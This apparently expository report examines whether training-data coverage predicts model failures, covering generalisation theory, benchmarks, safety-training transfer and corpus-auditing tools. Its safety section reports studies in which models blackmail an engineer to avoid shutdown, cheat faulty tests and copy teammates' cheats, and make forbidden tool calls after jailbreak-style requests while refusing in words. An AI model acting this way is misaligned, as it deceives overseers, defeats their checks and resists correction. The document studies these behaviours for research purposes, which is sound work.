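Models tend to perform worse where their training data are thin, but the relationship is loose. Some succeed at tasks that don't appear in their training data, and even the best sometimes make mistakes about everyday things such as coffee mugs. This matters because a coverage requirement is only useful if the gaps it counts lead to failures.

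### The classical account

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two groups, when the data it meets in use differ from the data it learned from. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from existing users' email and now has to work for a new user. Leaving sampling error aside, they prove that

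$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of the old email that filter $h$ sorts wrongly, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same share for the new user. The distance $d$ between the old email $D_S$ and the new email $D_T$ depends on how often two filters of the same type, $h_1$ and $h_2$, can disagree:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{h_1,\,h_2}\bigl|\Pr_{D_S}[h_1 \ne h_2] - \Pr_{D_T}[h_1 \ne h_2]\bigr|$$

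Suppose two filters disagree on 2% of the old messages and 12% of the new ones, and no other pair of filters has a larger gap between its two rates. Half the distance is then 10 percentage points.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single filter of this type could achieve. It is small if all users agree on what counts as spam. If the old error is 3% and $\lambda$ is 2%, the filter will sort at most 15% of the new user's messages wrongly, and possibly far fewer.

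Training data can cover every request and still teach wrong answers, so a coverage count can miss the problem that $\lambda$ describes. Suppose the shop shortens its refund deadline, which changes the right answer to 20% of requests. Customers send the same messages as before, so the distance is zero. But any fixed answer to an affected request is wrong under either the old deadline or the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 20%. The shop would have to retrain the assistant or include the current deadline in its input.

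### Why nobody can calculate the distance for a chatbot

Estimating the distance doesn't require knowing the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues mix old and new examples and train another classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, the distance is close to zero. If the best such classifier misclassifies 40% of each set, the distance is $2(1 - 0.4 - 0.4) = 0.4$.

This requires a representative sample from each side. As with the refund assistant's 288 cells, the two sides usually belong to different organisations, and nobody can sample next year's requests.

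*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that each training stage has its own distribution and therefore its own distance. In an open-ended deployment, nobody can list or bound the possible shifts at design time, so the second sample is undefined.

Even with both samples, the bound would be useless for a large neural network. The full version adds a term for sampling error,

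$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of examples from each side, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and $v$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible this type of classifier is. With $v$ at one million and a billion examples from each side, this term alone is about 0.83, so the bound couldn't rule out an error rate of 83%. The theorem also applies only to choices between two labels, whereas a chatbot writes free text.

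The theory still gives a reason to expect good performance when new inputs resemble the training data and the right answers haven't changed. It doesn't show that models must perform badly on other inputs, so researchers have to test how well they do.

### Do models know frequent facts better?

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studies 25 types of fact, such as which city is a country's capital or which instrument a musician plays. It counts how often the two names in each fact appeared together in the pre-training data. For two OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3, this meant searching about two trillion tokens.

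They then looked at how the models represent these facts internally. For some types of fact, one simple mathematical operation (a linear transformation) converts the model's representation of nearly any subject, such as Miles Davis, into its representation of the answer, "trumpet". To test whether the model relies on this operation, the researchers edited its representation of Miles Davis and checked whether it then answered "guitar". They scored each type of fact by how often such edits worked.

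The scores correlated strongly with how often the names appeared together (0.82). The scores were consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a type of fact had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. This was true regardless of when in training the models reached these counts.

These numbers concern how a model stores facts, not whether it answers correctly, so they are poorly suited to serve as the threshold $\tau$ in the coverage formula. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. A threshold of 1,000 would have marked these facts as uncovered. The numbers are also averages over a whole type of fact, so the average for capitals could exceed 1,000 even if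 half of them were missing from the data.

A model can also learn more from the same number of examples when its training corpus is larger. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small language models on words from their own training data. In one test, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "The cat is sleeping on the mat" than to the same sentence with "boat" in place of "cat". Across all the tests, accuracy fell by about 21 points from frequent to rare words for models trained on 10 million words, and by 16 points for those trained on 100 million. But when words appeared the same number of times, models trained on the larger corpus learned them better. Presumably a model learns more from each appearance of a rare word if it already knows the words around it. If so, 30 refund conversations could be enough for one model and too few for another.

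*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), an influential study of models trained on images and captions, reported that accuracy on a concept rose by roughly equal steps each time its frequency in the training data grew by the same factor, with no threshold. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird species added ten points of accuracy, another ten would take 10,000 pictures in total. Setting a minimum number of examples therefore means deciding how much accuracy justifies collecting more data.

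These results are largely correlational. Frequent concepts may also be easier, or appear in more varied contexts. To find out whether missing data cause failures, researchers need to add the missing examples and test the same model again.

### When is a test outside the training data?

Researchers used to test image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of ordinary photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital artefacts. This tested how models handled unfamiliar inputs, as long as they had been trained only on clean photographs. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned web images, already contains pictures with these flaws. A model trained on it may do well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen such pictures before.

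They therefore designed six artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a picture from tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested a large model, trained it further on more than 336,000 images with these distortions, and tested it again:

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
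| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard lighting | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| None | 99.8% | 99.2% |

This is good evidence that filling a gap helps, because the researchers tested the same model on the same distortions before and after. In the first column, the model's accuracy ranges from 25% to 88%, although it had probably seen almost no examples of any of the six distortions. Knowing that a distortion was missing from the data would therefore have helped a developer very little in predicting how badly the model would handle it. The best models also matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

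Li and colleagues give three reasons to think their images are less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C. They easily found web images resembling ImageNet-C's distortions, their images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is by a standard measure of image features (about 70 against 40), and models perform worse on them. The third reason can't help settle whether unfamiliar inputs cause failures, because if we identify unfamiliar inputs by models' failures, the conclusion is true by definition.

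The problem is worse for models that answer questions about images. Lin, Bai and colleagues explain in *OODBench* (2026) that older tests used categories missing from the training data, which assumes that someone can list the categories in that data. Models that learn from captions have no such list, and most of their developers don't publish the data. Lin and colleagues conclude that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs becomes "ill-defined".

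They instead count an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form. To find such objects, they used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well a word matches an image. They put an object in the "hard" set if both models scored the match as poor. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a street scene contains a certain kind of object. Most of the ten models they tested lost 20% to 30% in accuracy on the hard set, and GPT-4o lost 26%.

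These are older models, so the size of the drop is out of date. It is also unclear whether thin data caused it. Lin and colleagues present statistical evidence that their test items hardly overlap with the training data of open models, but they selected items that two models matched poorly. A handbag half hidden behind a parked car is hard for anyone to spot, however many handbags the training data contained. Asking three of the models to work step by step also raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10%, without new training data.

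### Success without matching examples

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. No training corpus could have contained the proof, because no one had proved the conjecture before.

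Whether the training data "covered" the problem depends on how finely the data are divided into cells. A cell for number theory would have been full, since a great deal of it has been published, but a cell for proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would have been empty. The success shows that a model can combine familiar material to solve a problem it has never seen solved, but it doesn't show that the model could have done so without number theory in its training data.

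Failed attempts also do unusually little harm in mathematics. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a wrong step wastes little more than computing time. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work. A refund assistant usually gets one attempt, and nothing checks its answer before the customer reads it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, provides a test closer to everyday use. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

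The gap did have an effect, since it doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But anyone who had compared the two models only by how much they had read about cyberattacks would probably have ranked them in the wrong order. One likely explanation is that hacking draws on programming, networking and debugging, which the model still needed for legitimate work. The filter may also have missed some material. (Whether a model that has learned such skills refuses to misuse them is a separate question, about safety training.)

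Agents can also succeed without matching examples by looking up the facts they need. Wang and colleagues argue that adjusting a model cannot supply facts missing from both its training data and its inputs, such as the contents of a private document. The shop's assistant, however, doesn't need training data about a particular customer's parcel if it can query the order system. It still needs to have learned when to query the system and what to do if the query fails, so tools shift the need for training data from facts to procedures.

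Wang and colleagues also write that a method limited to the range of its training data cannot cover an open-ended deployment. This is correct as a statement about what the data contain, but it doesn't follow that a model fails whenever an input falls outside that range.

### Failure on familiar ground

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

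Some of this drop would be expected from independent errors. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, four in a row would all be right 89% of the time. If a few missing topics had caused the errors, the models would have failed the same families every time, and the stricter score would have stayed close to 97%. Instead, the errors were scattered, and the five best models passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough. They could do all the tasks but not consistently, which doesn't look like the result of an empty cell.

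The errors weren't spread evenly over subjects. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. Perhaps mugs are common in the training data but questions about steam are not. As with the Riemann hypothesis, a narrow enough category will always have no training examples, so the results can't completely rule out thin data as a cause. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the percentages are not error rates for everyday use.

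Wording can matter even when the task stays the same. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes an experiment with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in which 21 models received several versions of each problem. The median model failed at least one other version of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original wording. It also solved at least one other version of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. Still, for the median model, the original wording gave a different result from most of the other versions in only 3.4% of problems.

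All versions of a maths problem would fall into the same cell of almost any reference domain. The model's performance in a cell is therefore a rate, which a developer has to estimate from repeated tests.

### Measuring coverage in the answers

Pre-training loss measures how well a model has learned its data overall, based on how well it predicts text held back from training. Like topic counts, it is an imperfect guide to failures, because a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better performance on a given task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On some of the others, performance jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the held-back text could even reverse which of two training corpora seemed better for a task.

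In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure coverage by looking at the model's answers. They define it as whether the model gives good answers enough probability that a limited number of attempts will find one. They assume a procedure called Best-of-N, in which the model writes $N$ answers and a scoring method picks the best. If a good answer has a 1% chance on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts will produce it is about 63%. If its chance is one in a million, 100 attempts will almost certainly not produce it.

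For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ from the data, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the answer in the data and $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. The coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of answers in the data that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so lower values are better. Suppose the shop's records contain three kinds of reply to a complaint about a damaged item:

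| Reply | Share in the data | Model's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 60% | 89% | 0.7 |
| Ask for a photograph | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Pass to a colleague | 10% | 1% | 10 |

With $N = 2$, the model misses the second and third replies, so the profile is 40%. With $N = 5$, it misses only the third, and the profile is 10%. With $N = 20$, it misses nothing. The more attempts the shop can make, the less it matters that the model neglects some replies.

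Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to work. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that learning to predict the next token tends to produce a good profile, even when the usual measures of fit are very poor. Suppose a certain reply makes up one in 10,000 replies, and the training data contain 1,000 replies. There is a 90% chance that this reply is missing from the data, in which case a model that copies the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero. One standard measure of fit, the KL divergence, is then infinite, but the coverage profile gets worse by only 0.01 percentage points.

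In experiments with a small reasoning task, the standard measure kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse. For large $N$, the profile better predicted whether repeated attempts would succeed.

This approach gives "enough" a practical meaning, because $N$ is the number of attempts someone is willing to pay for, whereas a coverage threshold of 30 examples is a rule of thumb. It also does not penalise a model for thin data if the model still answers well.

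But the theory assumes that the training data cover the task reasonably well. Chen and colleagues write that there is "little hope" of good coverage for a task otherwise. So before applying the theory to Polish refund disputes, we need to know whether the corpus contains good answers to them.

The profile also can't generally be calculated, because nobody knows the true probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$. It can be calculated when one model learns from another, since the teacher's probabilities are available. Chen and colleagues also propose ways to choose between versions of a model by comparing them with each other. These help a developer but don't give an outsider a figure to check.

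The profile weights each case by how often it occurs, which is a serious weakness for safety. The thief with the stolen account sends one request in 10,000, so a model with no good answer to him loses only 0.01 percentage points. Counting cells has its faults, but it would give the thief a separate cell.

Best-of-N also needs a way to recognise the best answer. Lean provides this for proofs, but if a refund assistant gives the right reply only once in 20 attempts, a customer who sees only the first will usually get a wrong answer.

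An auditor could measure something similar without knowing the true probabilities. They would give the model prompts from a stated list, draw $N$ answers to each, and count the prompts with at least one good answer. Setting $N$ to one would match what customers experience. However, this would test the model and would not provide the evidence about training data that Article 10 of the AI Act requires.

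## Does safety training in some situations carry over to others?

Safety training is the hardest case for coverage. During post-training, developers show a model a limited number of situations in which it should refuse, ask or stop, and rely on it to behave well in the rest. A tool can sometimes supply a fact the model lacks, but a gap in safety training can go unnoticed until the model meets the situation, and by then it may already have done harm.

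### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Much safety training has taught models what to write, but companies now use the same models as agents that act through tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) compared what six models wrote with what they did. The researchers gave the models simulated tools in six professional domains and asked them to retrieve data they weren't allowed to use. Each domain had seven such requests, most using a known technique for getting around safety training, and two legitimate requests as a control. The researchers also varied the wording and, in some runs, added either a safety reminder or encouragement to use tools to the system prompt. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs.

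They counted a run as safe if the model never attempted a forbidden tool call. With nothing added to the system prompt, the share of safe runs depended heavily on the domain:

| Domain | Average of six models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 56% | 33% | 98% |
| Law | 54% | 41% | 94% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 33% | 15% | 90% |
| Finance | 33% | 9% | 80% |
| Computer infrastructure | 21% | 5% | 49% |
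| Education | 20% | 2% | 67% |

A developer who had tested only employment would have greatly overestimated how safe the models were in education. Employment and law were the two safest domains for every model, but the order of the other four varied. By Cartagena and Teixeira's own figures, GPT-5.2 was safer in infrastructure than in pharmaceuticals, although they write that no model reversed the ranking. The scoring may explain some of the differences between domains. In most domains, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, while in pharmaceuticals and infrastructure, whether a call counted also depended on which data the model requested.

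Safety varied even more between models than between domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 80% of runs, and the other five models in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's advantage therefore came mostly from not using tools, which is little help to a company whose product depends on them.

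In some runs, the model refused the request in its final message after it had already made a forbidden call. Even with the safety reminder, this still happened 219 times in about 4,500 runs, and at least once with every model. Almost half of these cases were in law, one of the two safest domains. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it also made a forbidden call.

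These cases are less alarming than they sound. The researchers scored only the final message, and they counted a refusal only if it revealed no personal data. A model may have fetched some records, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. Refusing at that point limits the damage when the tool is a database, but it would be too late if the tool had already paid out money.

The results mean that in a dataset of conversations, an example of refusing in words doesn't necessarily cover refusing in action. Suppose the refund assistant's training data includes 50 conversations in which someone asks for another customer's address and the assistant declines. With a threshold of 30, the cell for address requests passes. If the shop then connects the assistant to its customer database, the same request belongs to a new cell, "address request with database access", which has no examples.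 Counting examples by type of request alone would not show this gap.

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that models select tools and write text through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mainly shaped the writing. The two processes can't be entirely separate, because the safety reminder, which is only text, raised the share of safe runs for all six models (from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2). The researchers couldn't see any model's training data, so they couldn't check whether it lacked examples with tools.

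In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the environments used to train these models for harmlessness were conversations without tool calls, whereas in the test the model acted as an agent. They concluded that gaps in the safety data were largely responsible, after also considering whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Further training on harmlessness didn't make the behaviour worse, and better safety data reduced it.

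They think that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Few people would think to include the assistant's name when specifying a reference domain.

### What other agents are doing

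Even a careful list of risks can leave out something important. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) divides agents' unsafe behaviour into 16 kinds, such as gradually drifting from the original objective, and tests each kind with 67 scenarios, 1,072 in all. If coverage means at least 60 scenarios per kind, the tests cover the whole list. Across the 12 agents tested, judge models rated an average of 47% of episodes unsafe. But each episode has only one agent, which uses simulated tools while a simulated user puts pressure on it, so the tests leave out risks that arise when agents work together.

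Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those who saw that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

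Suppose a developer used Jia and colleagues' 16 kinds of behaviour as the reference domain for its training data and had enough examples of each, all with an agent working alone. Coverage would be 100%. If the developer then added a dimension for what other agents are doing, with four values (no teammates, honest teammates, an accepted cheat and a rejected cheat), there would be 64 cells and the same data would cover 25% of them.

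The four values need to be separate because rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but that they can also learn a method from any cheat they see. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat may have been the agents' only example of a solution that passed.

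Adding teammates to the list of dimensions wouldn't have been enough. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. In a comparison group of team agents who had an empty record and weren't told this, only 4 of 68 cheated. How the system decides what to accept therefore seems to be another dimension, which a developer could easily overlook after adding teammates.

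All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the percentages don't measure how often cheating spreads in ordinary use. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Claude models have had other problems in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared how five Claude models worked alone and in teams of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the result depended on which goal the agents gave up.

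Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the results for the other two models differed by five points or less. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, which a developer couldn't have predicted from the sepsis result.

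Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients, or try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. For the recommender, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. A language model measured the behaviours by reading the transcripts. It knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgement even though it was told to rely on quoted evidence.

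Each programmer had instructions for only one part of the software, and staying within an assigned task is usually sensible. An agent that learned from solo tasks both to keep to its instructions and to check its finished work may never have had to choose between them. In a team, the two can conflict because nobody's instructions include checking the finished work. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The written requirements alone raised safety modestly on the sepsis task but didn't lead agents to test the complete program more often.

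### Teaching principles instead of cases

Developers can now add teamwork to their training data, but they will still miss the next dimension that turns out to matter. The alternative is to teach the model principles it can use to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations.

OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revised Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

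For example, a customer might ask for a refund one day after the deadline because she has been in hospital. If the shop's instructions don't mention illness, an assistant that follows only their wording will refuse. One with good judgement might pass the request to a colleague, but it shouldn't decide by itself that the shop would want to pay. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the new Spec that warns about both errors: following instructions too literally in cases nobody anticipated, and substituting the model's own judgement for that of the people it serves.

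Principles still need examples, and Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers. A model could handle all of those correctly without learning what to do when two values conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The Spec therefore states an aim and is not yet evidence that the approach works.

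Anthropic's published constitution emphasizes Claude's character more, while the Model Spec, in Mowshowitz's reading, is still mainly principles and rules of action. Anthropic has also published results on how well training on its constitution carries over. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets, then tested whether they would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime when tempted to in fictional scenarios.

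| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists while discussing its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with discussion of values | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

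The second and third rows are the most relevant to coverage. Both datasets contain the same kind of situation and the right action, so a count of situations would give them the same coverage. Yet one left five times as much misbehaviour as the other, and the results changed little when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations.

The advice dataset achieved its result with conversations in which a person, not the AI, faced the dilemma. Its quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the rate without extra training. They conclude that reasons matter more than actions. That is plausible, but rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

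In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of reasons more cleanly with a deliberately simple experiment. They trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by attachment to American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations alone didn't determine how the models would behave on other topics, so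 counting the conversations couldn't have predicted that behavior.

They also tested the method in a more realistic scenario, where a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to do harm. Training on documents explaining the desired principles, then on example conversations, reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With far more conversations, however, the second model reached almost the same result without the documents. At least on this test, enough examples can apparently substitute in part for explanations.

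Li and colleagues then compared giving reasons with covering more cases directly. They expanded five rules with either explanations or many detailed subrules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both versions did better than the bare rules, but explanations did more than subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. The first Qwen model did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The second did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time.

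More varied situations also help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to their existing harmful requests and made the system prompts more complex. The model never needed the tools, but it improved faster on the three temptations. They call the effect "small but significant" in their results, but describe the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in their introduction. The improvements added up when they combined methods, so their evidence favours teaching reasons and broadening the data together.

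### What evidence could replace a coverage requirement?

If a developer asked a regulator to accept evidence that its safety training carries over to new situations, instead of a count of the situations in its data, the tests would have to differ from the training in ways the developer hadn't chosen. Someone else could choose the tests after training had finished, and vary the tools, the teammates or the rule for accepting work as well as the wording. Kutasov and colleagues kept their main test separate from most of the training data, but they knew what it contained and used it to test many versions of their datasets.

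Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations resembling those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on such temptations.

The number of different situations tested matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a tester draws three types of situation at random, such as blackmail, sabotage and framing someone, and the model handles all of them safely. The calculation that gave the shop 299 runs per cell shows that the tester can be 95% confident only that the model would fail at most 63% of all types, however often the tester repeats each one. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 types. Drawing types at random also requires a list to draw from, and an open-ended system has no reference domain to supply one.

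An overall pass rate would also be too weak, because Cartagena and Teixeira's averages ranged from 20% to 56% across domains. The regulator would need a result for each important domain and separate limits for the most serious harms. The developer would have to repeat the tests after any later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through further training on harmlessness, but they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

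Finally, the regulator would need to know what the training data contained. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted its teammates' cheating every time in Vaid's test. Principles it learned elsewhere may have carried over to teamwork, or Anthropic may have trained it on very similar cases. The test results fit both explanations. To show that a situation was new to the model, a developer needs a record of the situations in the model's training data. A coverage count would start from the same record.

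## What can auditing tools show about a corpus and the model trained on it?

Auditing tools can count the documents in a training corpus, find any phrase in it and sort its pages by subject, but none can yet list the situations from which a model learned how to behave. How close they come depends on what an auditor wants to know and on whether the developer lets anyone see the data.

### What the makers write down

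An auditor would normally start with the documentation. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about it, such as why and how they collected it and what it contains. A data card is a structured summary of similar information. For the refund assistant's 1,193 conversations, a datasheet could include the table of request types and languages, because someone at the shop can read and sort the conversations.

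Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's In My Big Data?* that large web corpora usually come with a description of how their makers built them, but not of what they contain. They also find that many datasheet questions, such as whether each example has a label, suit datasets made for a single task. Other questions, such as what the examples represent, still apply to a web corpus, but its makers would need software to answer them for billions of pages.

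### Counting and searching

Elazar and colleagues built such software, called WIMBD after the initials of their paper's title. WIMBD counts things by dividing the corpus among many processors and adding up their tallies. This is simple for properties like document length, which have a manageable number of possible values. There are far too many possible ten-token sequences to tally this way, so the program converts each sequence into a short code and counts the codes. Different sequences occasionally share a code, which makes these counts slightly inexact.

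WIMBD searches a corpus using an index that lists the documents containing each word. An auditor could use it to find every document that contains both "refund" and "stolen".

Elazar and colleagues examined ten corpora and found that about half the documents in two of them, RedPajama (text) and LAION-2B-en (image captions), were duplicates. This count includes every member of a group of identical documents, so removing the extra copies would shrink a corpus by less than half. In LAION-2B-en, the 1.25 billion duplicates (54% of the corpus) formed 342 million groups, and keeping one document from each group would shrink the corpus by about 39%. In a third corpus, OSCAR, one notice about registering to log in appeared 1.8 million times.

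Duplicates can inflate coverage, since 30 copies of one complaint would meet a threshold of 30 examples. Removing exact copies helps only partly. The makers of C4, another corpus, had removed these, but it still contained many pages from a phone-number lookup site that differed only in the number. Elazar and colleagues found these pages by looking for unusually common document lengths.

They also searched four of the corpora for the questions in 82 test sets. RedPajama contained all of one set, COPA, so a model trained on RedPajama could do well on COPA by remembering it. They report that 67 of the sets did not appear in the corpora, but they seem to have counted a set as appearing only if at least 5% of its questions were in one of the corpora, so some of the 67 may have had a few matches.

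A count's accuracy also depends on the search pattern. Elazar and colleagues estimated that one corpus contained 4 billion phone numbers, but when they checked 100 matches by hand, only 66 were phone numbers. In LAION-2B-en, only 7 of 100 were. A pattern for "customer disputes a refund" would be much harder to write than one for a phone number.

### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made it possible to count a phrase of any length in 5 trillion tokens of text. Storing a separate count for every phrase would take too much space: for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases alone would fill 28 terabytes. They sort the suffixes of the text instead. A suffix is everything from some position to the end. Their toy example, the string "aabaca", has six suffixes, which look like this in alphabetical order:

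| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

Suffixes that begin with the same letters are next to each other. Rows 1 to 4 begin with "a", so "a" occurs four times in the string. Only row 3 begins with "ab", so "ab" occurs once, starting at the second letter.

To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. It can check whether the phrase comes before or after the middle row alphabetically, then continue searching only in that half. Repeating this about 42 times finds one place among 5 trillion suffixes. The index stores only the text and the numbers in the right-hand column, not the suffixes, and takes seven bytes per token. On RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

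An auditor could use this to count "zwrot pieniędzy", Polish for "refund", in a corpus. The count would include shops' refund policies and news reports as well as disputes. It would leave out "zwrotu pieniędzy", the same phrase with a different grammatical ending.

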